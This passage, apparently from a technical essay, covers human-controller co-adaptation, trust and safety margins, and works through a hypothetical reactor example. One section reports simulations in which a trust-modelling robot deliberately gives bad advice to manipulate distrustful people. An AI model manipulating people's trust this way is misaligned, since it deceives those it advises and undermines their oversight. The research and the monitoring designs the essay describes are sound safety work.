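Fast machines helped people in the first game, but a fast-learning machine made things worse for people controlling a cursor with their muscles. Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, placed 64 electrodes on the forearms of 14 people, who tried to follow a moving target on a screen. Software called a decoder turned their muscle signals into cursor movement. It started from random settings and adjusted them about every 18 seconds. Each person completed 16 five-minute trials.

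Each update mixed the old decoder with the one that would have worked best on the previous 20 seconds of data. The fast version gave the new decoder a weight of 75 percent and the slow version 25 percent, so their time constants were about 13 seconds and one minute.

People tracked the target worse throughout the trial with the fast decoder than with the slow one, and they improved less. They also made smaller changes to how they used their muscles. With the slow decoder, the combination of user and decoder approached the values needed for accurate tracking and stable control, but with the fast decoder it moved away from them. In pilot tests, a middle speed worked about as well as the slow one, so only the fastest setting worsened performance.

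Madduri's explanation is that the fast decoder changed before users could adapt to it. Noise may also have contributed. If the errors in successive 20-second fits are independent, the fast decoder has about twice as much random error as the slow one, because it averages over fewer fits. Fitting the fast decoder to longer stretches of data could distinguish between the two explanations.

"Fast" also means different things in the two studies. The fastest machine in the game responded quickly but always in the same way, so people could learn what it would do. The fast decoder kept changing how it responded, so what people had learned soon became outdated. The reactor's retuning is more like the decoder's changes. An engineer who wants the operator to understand the controller should therefore let it react quickly to disturbances but change its parameters slowly.

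Madduri also varied a penalty on decoder effort, which is roughly how much the decoder amplifies the muscle signals. In a simplified version of the underlying model, the user and decoder have no stable equilibrium unless both are penalized for effort. The penalty acts much like leakage in an adaptive controller. When the decoder's penalty was ten times higher, the decoder did less and the users did more, but tracking error did not change detectably, so measuring performance alone can miss a shift in effort between them.

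Individual users also responded differently when the decoder amplified their signals more. Some reduced their effort and kept the same cursor speed, others kept up their effort and moved the cursor faster, and the rest did a bit of both. *Nature Machine Intelligence* has published the study, according to Gillam (2026) in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*.

Other work on such interfaces offers similar but less complete evidence. In De Santis (2021), *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, simulated users and interfaces settled sooner when both adapted, and a fairly broad range of interface learning rates worked well. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a robot that assists wrist movement estimated what each of 20 people was trying to do. For a representative participant, the estimate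 levelled off within about 20 seconds in two-minute trials. That figure describes the robot's adaptation. The study also recorded the person's torque and muscle activity.

The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a longer experiment, in which a decoder that updated along with the brain signals of 10 users became about 20 percent more accurate over six hours. This improvement doesn't show how much the users themselves changed.

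The machine may not need to keep learning. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, proved that, under their model's assumptions, a user and a decoder that both learn cannot do better than a user who learns optimally with the best fixed decoder. That decoder is hard to find in advance, particularly if the signals change over time. For a plant that changes little, though, the proof supports letting the controller learn during commissioning and then fixing its parameters.

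### Automation driven by the operator's engagement

In the 1990s, NASA researchers used the same equipment to build a reinforcing loop and a balancing loop. In *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995) calculated an index of a person's engagement from the brain's electrical activity and used it to switch a task between manual and automatic control.

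In the balancing version, the system switched the task to manual when the person's engagement fell, which gave them more to do, and to automatic when it rose. The reinforcing version did the opposite, so when engagement fell, the automation took over and left the person with even less to do.

Pope and colleagues compared several indices and preferred the one that gave stable operation under balancing feedback and unstable operation under reinforcing feedback. Because they used that pattern to choose the index, their data aren't an independent test of it.

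Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, repeated the comparison with 36 students, up from six people in the original. The students used a joystick to keep a moving marker on target whenever the task was manual. The index updated every two seconds, and the feedback alternated between the two versions every four minutes over three 16-minute trials.

With the index that Pope and colleagues had preferred, the task switched between manual and automatic more often under balancing feedback, as expected, because such a loop keeps reversing small changes. Two other indices showed no consistent pattern. In later experiments, Freeman, Mikulka and colleagues (2000) also found more switches under balancing feedback.

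Tracking error during manual control averaged 11.07 under balancing feedback and 12.03 under reinforcing feedback, a difference of 8 percent. Freeman had these data for only 18 people. The advantage of balancing feedback did not detectably depend on the index, although only one index had produced the expected switching. With six people per index, the experiment could easily have missed such a dependence. It is therefore hard to say whether people tracked better because the loop kept them engaged or for some other reason, such as shorter spells of manual control.

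These experiments are the most direct laboratory comparison of the two kinds of loop, but they cover only part of the reactor problem. They measured the operator's engagement and the automation's mode. The rule for switching modes was fixed, so the automation did not learn. The operator also never decided whether to rely on it.

### Which links have evidence from people

| Link in the loop | Evidence from people | Main gap |
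|---|---|---|
| Performance changes trust | Many experiments, including the pasteurizer studies | Few records longer than a few days |
| Trust changes reliance and checking | Simulators and games, with effects of varying strength | Experienced crews in working plants |
| A person's actions change what the machine learns | Chasnov and colleagues, Madduri | Learning from the absence of corrections |
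| Machine learning changes a person's actions | Chasnov and colleagues, Madduri | An effect that passes through trust |
| Retuning uses up the safety margin | None in these experiments, only models and simulations | Margin measured with an operator present |
| Visible margin loss changes trust | None | The size and delay of the effect |

The third row is the easiest to overstate. The decoder in the muscle-control study learned from people's actions, whereas the reactor's reinforcing loop depends on the controller learning from the absence of actions that operators have stopped taking because their trust has grown.

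None of these studies measured trust, retuning and safety margin together. Results for the separate links can't simply be multiplied to give a loop gain, because they come from different people doing different tasks. For example, a student's response to a poor colour-matching aid can't be combined with a decoder's response to forearm muscles to estimate the loop gain for a reactor crew.

Field records could fill some of the gap. A self-adjusting insulin pump is a promising case because one log could hold the pump's changing settings, the user's overrides and how far the user's blood sugar was from a dangerous low. The user would still have to report their trust from time to time. Records of people reviewing an AI agent's actions could show that people check less as they gain experience, but they would reveal mutual adaptation only if they also showed when and how the agent changed. The existing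 long-term studies do not track changes in both the person and the machine. The 12-week colonoscopy comparison, for example, measured the doctors' skill but not any retuning of the AI.

### From minutes to months

The experiments by Chasnov and colleagues are a fair test of whether quick adjustments settle, even though the trials were short. Whether a trial is long enough to show settling depends on how many time constants it covers, and a 40-second trial covers about seven time constants of the slowest adapting machine they used.

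Experiments on mutual adaptation reveal little about slow changes. If an operator's trust has a time constant of a week, it would complete about 0.1 percent of its change during a 14-minute session and under 4 percent in six hours. Manual skill fades even more slowly. An operator and controller could therefore appear settled at the end of a session when the operator's trust and skill had barely begun to change.

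A reactor controller would also update far less often. The machine in the first game made 2,400 updates in each trial. A reactor controller that retunes every four hours would need 400 days to make as many. By then the crew, the feed and the condition of the equipment may all have changed, so the equilibrium could move faster than the operator and controller approach it.

People in these games could also experiment freely, because a bad choice did no harm. They moved the cursor, watched the bar and moved again, and random starting positions and reversed controls kept them exploring. A reactor operator should not swing the temperature back and forth to find out how the controller will respond.

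Even if operators did experiment, they would probably see only the immediate effect of a correction. Manual cooling changes the temperature within minutes, but the controller may not change its setting until hours later, after the shift has ended. An operator who judges the correction by the next few minutes misses the controller's response, just as someone playing against the slow machine misses its response.

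The bar on the screen showed the person's entire cost, but the reactor's display may not show the lost margin. People who reliably minimise the cost they can see will also settle reliably when that cost leaves out the danger.

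## Monitoring margins and changing the loop

A plant's first few weeks of data show very little about whether its operator and controller will settle. In the linear model, after a lasting push of 5 margin points, the pair with a loop gain of 0.72 settles and the pair with a loop gain of 1.08 does not, but their early records look alike. The losses below assume that trust and tuning both have time constants of ten shifts.

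| Shifts since the push began | Points lost, loop gain 0.72 | Points lost, loop gain 1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 40 | 8.9 | 12.1 |
| 100 | 14.2 | 31.8 |

At 0.15 °C per margin point, the two working temperatures differ by only 0.12 °C after 20 shifts, too little to notice in the normal scatter of a temperature trace, but by 2.6 °C after 100 shifts. The unstable pair runs out of margin after about 240 shifts.

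Most of the early loss comes from the push itself. With trust held constant, 4.3 points would still have been lost by shift 20, so by then the loop has added only 1.3 points to the loss in the stable pair and 2.1 in the unstable one. The two records are so similar that fitting a curve to them is unlikely to distinguish the pairs. The plant has to deliberately test the margin and each half of the loop.

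### Testing the margin

A clean safety record is a poor measure of margin. A hundred shifts without an incident are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with an incident rate of 3 percent per shift, or one every 33 shifts.

A direct test is better. At a quiet time, the crew cuts the coolant flow by a small, known amount and records how far the temperature rises and how long the controller takes to bring it back. From these measurements, an engineer can work out how much cooling is in reserve. The test can also show that the limit has moved, for example because deposits have built up in the heat exchanger. The crew should try it in a simulator first and keep the disturbance well below the largest one the reactor has survived.

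The log should record tuning, reliance, overrides and checks using the same clock. If a server timestamps the settings but the times of checks come from a handwritten shift log, a change in checking may appear to come before the change in settings that caused it.

The number of overrides needs to be read alongside the number of checks. If overrides fall from ten a week to two while checks fall from 80 to 16, operators still find a problem in one check out of eight but are checking less often. If checks instead stay at 80, the controller has probably improved.

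*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance from the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC (announced in NSA, 2025), recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors, including their own senses. It lists model drift and overreliance as separate risks. In the reactor, each can worsen the other, so checking the controller against its own thermometer gives little protection.

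### Freezing one side at a time

In a freeze test, the engineer opens the loop by stopping the retuning, leaves everything else alone and watches whether reliance and checking still change. In the linear model, trust has almost settled after three time constants, or 30 shifts. If checks keep falling long after that, something other than retuning is responsible, such as a busier neighbouring unit or fading skill. If they settle, the engineer repeats the test at a second setting. The change in settled checks per degree of difference between the two settings is the operator's contribution to the loop gain.

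The other test fixes review at, say, 12 checks per shift and lets the controller retune. If the setting keeps rising without levelling off, the controller is drifting by itself, and no change in operator trust will stop it. Repeating the test with a different number of checks measures the controller's half of the loop, which is how many degrees the setting changes per check.

Multiplying the gains of the two halves of the loop gives the loop gain. The units cancel, so plant staff can estimate it without measuring trust, although they then won't know why operators changed their behaviour.

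Operators who know that the controller's learning is frozen this month may watch it differently, so the crew should know that freezes will happen, but not necessarily when. A frozen controller also can't adapt to real changes in the plant, so each test needs a condition that ends it early.

Freeze tests find only the paths that somebody thought to freeze. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) addresses this problem in a search engine, where many models fed into one another and turning one off might leave the behavior of the rest of the system undefined. The method adds a small amount of random noise to a model's predictions and measures how much of it returns in the model's next predictions. Successive predictions are nearly always correlated, even without feedback, but the added noise can affect later predictions only through feedback. *Teaching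 Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) relates the method to instrumental variables, a standard way of separating causation from correlation.

For a linear loop, the estimated feedback is the slope of a regression of the next output on the noise. Its standard error is roughly s / (σ√n), where s is the scatter in the next output that earlier data cannot predict, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n is the number of independent trials.

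At the reactor, with s at 0.3 °C, σ at 0.2 °C and 100 trials, the standard error is 0.15, which is too large to tell 0.9 from 1.1. Each trial might also need 30 shifts for the effect to return through the loop, so 100 trials would take 3,000 shifts, or almost three years at three shifts a day. A search engine can run a huge number of trials at once, but at a single plant, two freeze tests will be more informative than the noise method. A company with many similar plants could use the noise method.

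### The levers

Raising q (the trust lost from visible margin loss) or lowering h (the margin lost per extra point of trust) reduces the loop gain. The other interventions affect timing, limits or skill.

| Lever | What it changes | Cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the margin to the operator | Raises q | Extra sensors, and a calculation that stays correct as the plant ages | Checks keep falling while the displayed margin shrinks |
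| Slow the retuning | Lengthens the tuning time constant | The controller follows real plant changes late | The setting still rises, only more slowly |
| Bound the retuning | Caps the margin that tuning can use | Lost output, and somebody must know a safe bound | The setting rests on the bound for weeks |
| Keep review independent of trust | Lowers h | Staff time | Operators log checks but miss planted faults |
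| Schedule manual practice | Keeps operators' corrections from getting worse | Lost output and some risk during practice | Practice hours hold steady while test scores fall |
| Shorten the delay of warnings | Makes q act sooner | More false alarms | Operators keep overriding a safe setting |

Slowing the retuning delays the loss but does not create an equilibrium. If the unstable pair's controller retunes at a quarter of the speed, the loss after 100 shifts drops from 31.8 points to 10.9 but keeps growing. Fixed review helps more. A rota that halves h in the stable pair lowers the loop gain from 0.72 to 0.36 and the final loss from 17.9 points to 7.8.

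A bound on the setting (the projection method from adaptive control) is the only measure here that still limits the loss if the estimated loop gain is wrong, so it should come first, followed by fixed review. Relying on a margin display alone would be a mistake until someone has measured how the plant's operators respond to one.

### Adjusting the display to the operator

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) tested a more ambitious display that varied how much information it showed according to a running estimate of the person's trust and workload. Participants in an online game searched 15 buildings per mission and chose light or heavy armour for each. A search in heavy armour always took 7 seconds. A search in light armour took 3 seconds, plus a 20-second penalty if the participant met gunmen. A robot scouted each building first and gave advice that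 was right 70 percent of the time.

The least transparent display gave only the robot's finding and its recommendation. The medium display added a bar showing how much danger the robot had sensed, and the most transparent display also included seven thermal images. Akash and colleagues fitted a model to data from 196 people, each of whom used all three displays in separate missions. They treated trust and workload as hidden states, each low or high, and inferred them from whether people followed the advice and how long they took to decide.

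More information could also lower trust. In most situations, the thermal images were the display most likely to move someone from high trust to low, which Akash and colleagues attributed to people being able to spot bad advice. The images were also the most likely to keep workload high.

A control policy then chose the display for each decision, balancing correct choices against speed. When both counted equally, it never used the images. When correct choices had 91 or 95 percent of the weight, it used them if the person's trust was very probably high. Two further experiments, with 100 and 97 people, compared three such policies with fixed displays. Always showing the images produced the best decisions, but they were slow. The adaptive policies came between the fixed low and high displays on both decision quality and speed. The 91 percent policy led to better but slower decisions than the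 fixed medium display.

The policy let designers trade accuracy for speed, but it did not prevent more mistakes than the full display. At a reactor, missing a dangerous setting matters much more than a few seconds of reading, so these results support showing the margin all the time.

The model's version of trust is also narrow and close to compliance. In its high-trust state people followed the advice 98 percent of the time, and in its low-trust state they rejected it more than 99 percent of the time. Akash and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. The model assumes that trust and workload don't affect each other, and they fitted it to displays that stayed the same for a whole mission, whereas the policy sometimes switched displays quickly. Akash's later dissertation, *Reimagining Human-Machine Interactions Through Trust-Based Feedback*, analyses how trust and workload interact. The robot's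 reliability never changed, so the experiment did not test how such a display affects a learning controller.

### When automation steers trust

Automation that steers an operator's trust adds another loop, and it may raise trust when that isn't warranted. In the linear model, an assistant that cancels a third of every settled change in trust lowers a loop gain of 0.72 to 0.48. If its designers instead reward it for keeping the controller in use, and it enlarges each change by half, the loop gain rises to 1.08 and the operator-controller pair no longer has a stable equilibrium.

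Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that advises a person whether to wear protective gear at each of 15 sites. The robot plans its advice using a model of the person's trust. In one version, it assumes that a distrustful person will do the opposite of what it recommends, so its best plan is to give that person bad advice on purpose. Bad advice lowers trust further, which makes the person more likely to do the opposite and therefore easier to steer. Guo and colleagues call this a strong reinforcing loop.

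The robot did not manipulate people when it assumed that those who distrusted it would use their own judgement. Adding a reward for gaining trust also prevented manipulation in most situations, but it raised the team's total losses by 6 to 9 percent when trust started low.

Few control-room operators are likely to do the exact opposite of what a controller recommends. The more general worry is that the robot manipulated people even though nobody had programmed it to deceive them. It had a model of trust and a goal that did not include trust, and manipulation was the efficient plan. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, similarly argue that a robot that models people's trust in its rationality can exploit that trust to pursue its own objective.

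Evidence suggests that adapting to trust can help people make better decisions. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) gave doctors 30 cases to diagnose with advice from a simulated AI, revealed the right answer after each case and asked for a trust rating. The doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. In studies with doctors and with laypeople answering science questions, the assistant gave reasons for its advice when trust was low and reasons it might be wrong when trust was high. These explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 percent when trust was low or high. A forced ten-second pause at high trust also reduced overreliance among the laypeople.

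In one intervention meant to increase trust, the assistant displayed a message that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning. The message didn't noticeably improve decisions.

Two other results suggest difficulties for a plant. Reasons to doubt the advice generally helped less when people saw them every time, so operators might also stop noticing a permanent margin display. Trust was also hard to infer from behaviour. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five methods of detecting high or low trust from interaction records, and none scored above about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect detection. An assistant that steers trust would therefore have to keep asking operators how much they trust the controller.

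The objection is a good reason not to give a controller the goal of raising trust, but it is a much weaker argument against a pause or against displaying a measured margin. Designers should keep trust ratings and override counts out of any objective the controller maximises. They should also compare trust with the directly measured margin, and switch the assistant off if trust rises while the margin falls.

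### The price of a check

Keeping review independent of trust takes time, and people tend to drop laborious checks once things go well. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an evolutionary game, in which successful strategies become more common. Users decide whether to adopt an AI product and how often to check it, while developers decide whether to make it safe. Trust here means the behaviour of checking less often, not an attitude. One type of user checks every round until the product has been safe three times in a row, then checks only a quarter of the time.

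A safe product is worth 4 units to a user. In the main simulations, making it safe costs the developer 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe one is only 0.1. When the cost of checking was low, developers in a very large population all made safe products. At a cost of 0.5 per check, the population cycled. Users stopped checking once developers made safe products, developers then made unsafe ones, and users resumed checking. At a cost of 1, developers made unsafe products and users abandoned them.

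Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers who learn from their own experience. In that version, safe development persisted at higher checking costs, especially when the learners changed their estimates slowly and explored more. With more exploration, 56 percent of developers were still safe at a cost of 2, while every developer was unsafe at 1.5 when learning was faster.

The thresholds depend on invented payoffs, and a reactor controller doesn't decide to cut corners, so none of these numbers should go into a plant model. The cycle is still relevant to plants, because good performance there also removes the checks that helped produce it. A plant should measure how long its checks take. Operators will probably skip a 20-minute margin calculation on a busy night, but they are more likely to do a two-minute check. Making checks easier may not be enough, however. In Biswas's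 simulation of overreliance, it helped far less than making checks visible to colleagues.

### Skill held in reserve

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, show that even a careful organization may cut manual practice when its automation works well. The organization in their model uses an automated checker and trained staff to find errors. It knows that skill fades without practice, and it bears all the losses from missed errors. But a better checker leaves fewer errors for staff to catch while it is working, so the organization pays for less practice.

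In the numerical example, replacing the least informative checker with the most informative one raises the share of errors detected from 86.8 to 99.3 percent while the checker works. If the checker fails after working for a long time, the organization that had the most informative checker detects only 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent for the organization that had the least informative one. Retraining starts immediately, and after ten periods the gap has narrowed to 6 percentage points.

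Promising to retrain staff after a failure does not protect the plant until the training takes effect. Suppose staff need a skill level of 1, lose 10 percent of their skill each period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure. They have to start at 1 / 0.9³, or 1.372, to still be at 1 in the last period before the training takes effect. Requiring enough skill to catch at least half of all errors during a failure raises the organization's cost by about 15 percent with the best checker and does not raise it with the two weaker ones.

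These parameters are illustrative, and the effect of better checkers depends on conditions that some tasks won't meet. For example, the effect can reverse if the checker is weak and staff are allowed very few false alarms. The model also leaves out trust, which makes it a useful warning for the reactor, since operators with perfectly calibrated trust could still end up out of practice.

Gan and Gan's most practical suggestion is to test people on planted errors with the checker off, and to count false alarms as well as detections. The sensitivity index d′ combines the two as z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into standard deviations of a normal curve. Suppose a crew detects 80 of 100 planted faults and raises 10 false alarms in 100 normal cases, then a year later detects 60 and raises 5. The detection rate has dropped by 20 points, but d′ has dropped only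 from 2.12 to 1.90, because the crew has also become more reluctant to raise an alarm. With tests of this size, the standard error of the difference in d′ is about 0.33, so the results don't yet show that skill has faded.

Some industries already require practice. According to Gan and Gan, licensed operators of US nuclear reactors must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter to keep their active status, and take an operating test every year. In aviation, US regulators encouraged manual flying in 2013, but an official audit in 2016 found that the regulators lacked a good way to determine how often pilots did it. A plant that schedules practice should log it and test whether it works.

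### From a log to a decision

In a hypothetical plant, the reactor started at 80 °C with 12 operator checks per shift. Its design limit is 95 °C. After 60 shifts without an incident, the plant's engineers review the log and then run the tests.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Working temperature | 82.5 °C |
| Checks per shift | 9.8 |
| Overrides per check | One in ten, unchanged |
| Direct cooling test | The real limit is 93.5 °C because the heat exchanger is dirty |
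| Largest disturbance in the log | A rise of 8 °C |
| Retuning frozen at 80.5 °C, then at 82.5 °C | Checks settle at 11.5, then 9.5 |
| Review held at 12 checks, then at 10 | Temperature settles at 81.0 °C, then 82.6 °C |

The margin today is 11.0 °C, compared with the 12.5 °C expected from the design limit. The steady override rate is a sign that operators are looking less often, not evidence that the controller has improved.

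In the freeze tests, operators dropped 1.0 check per shift for each extra degree (standard error 0.2). The controller added 0.8 °C for each check they dropped (standard error 0.12). The loop gain is the product of these estimates, 0.80. Their relative errors of 20 and 15 percent combine to 25 percent, which gives the gain a standard error of 0.20. Its approximate 95 percent range is 0.4 to 1.2, and there is roughly a one-in-six chance that it exceeds 1, in which case the pair has no stable equilibrium.

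With the central estimates, the pair settles at 85.0 °C and 7 checks per shift, which leaves a margin of 8.5 °C, barely more than the largest disturbance. If operators actually drop 1.125 checks per degree, the loop gain is 0.9, the temperature settles at 90.0 °C and the margin is 3.5 °C. An error well within the uncertainty of the tests would make the reactor unsafe, so the plant should change the loop.

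The engineers let the controller keep learning, with two restrictions. The first is that operators must make at least 10 checks per shift, however well the controller is doing. The second freeze test showed that the temperature then settles at 82.6 °C, which leaves a margin of 10.9 °C. The second restriction is a hard bound at 83.5 °C, which guarantees a margin of 10.0 °C if the checks stop working, as long as the limit stays at 93.5 °C. The required checks take about 15 minutes more per shift than the number the crew was heading toward, and the plant gives up the output it would have gained from running 2.4 °C hotter.

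The engineers also schedule a heat exchanger cleaning, which should restore 1.5 °C of margin, and repeat the cooling test every 60 shifts. They will install a margin display later, then repeat the first freeze test to see whether operators drop fewer checks per degree. If the temperature stays at the bound for more than ten shifts while the log still has ten checks per shift, the engineers will freeze the retuning at 82.5 °C and test the crew with planted faults.
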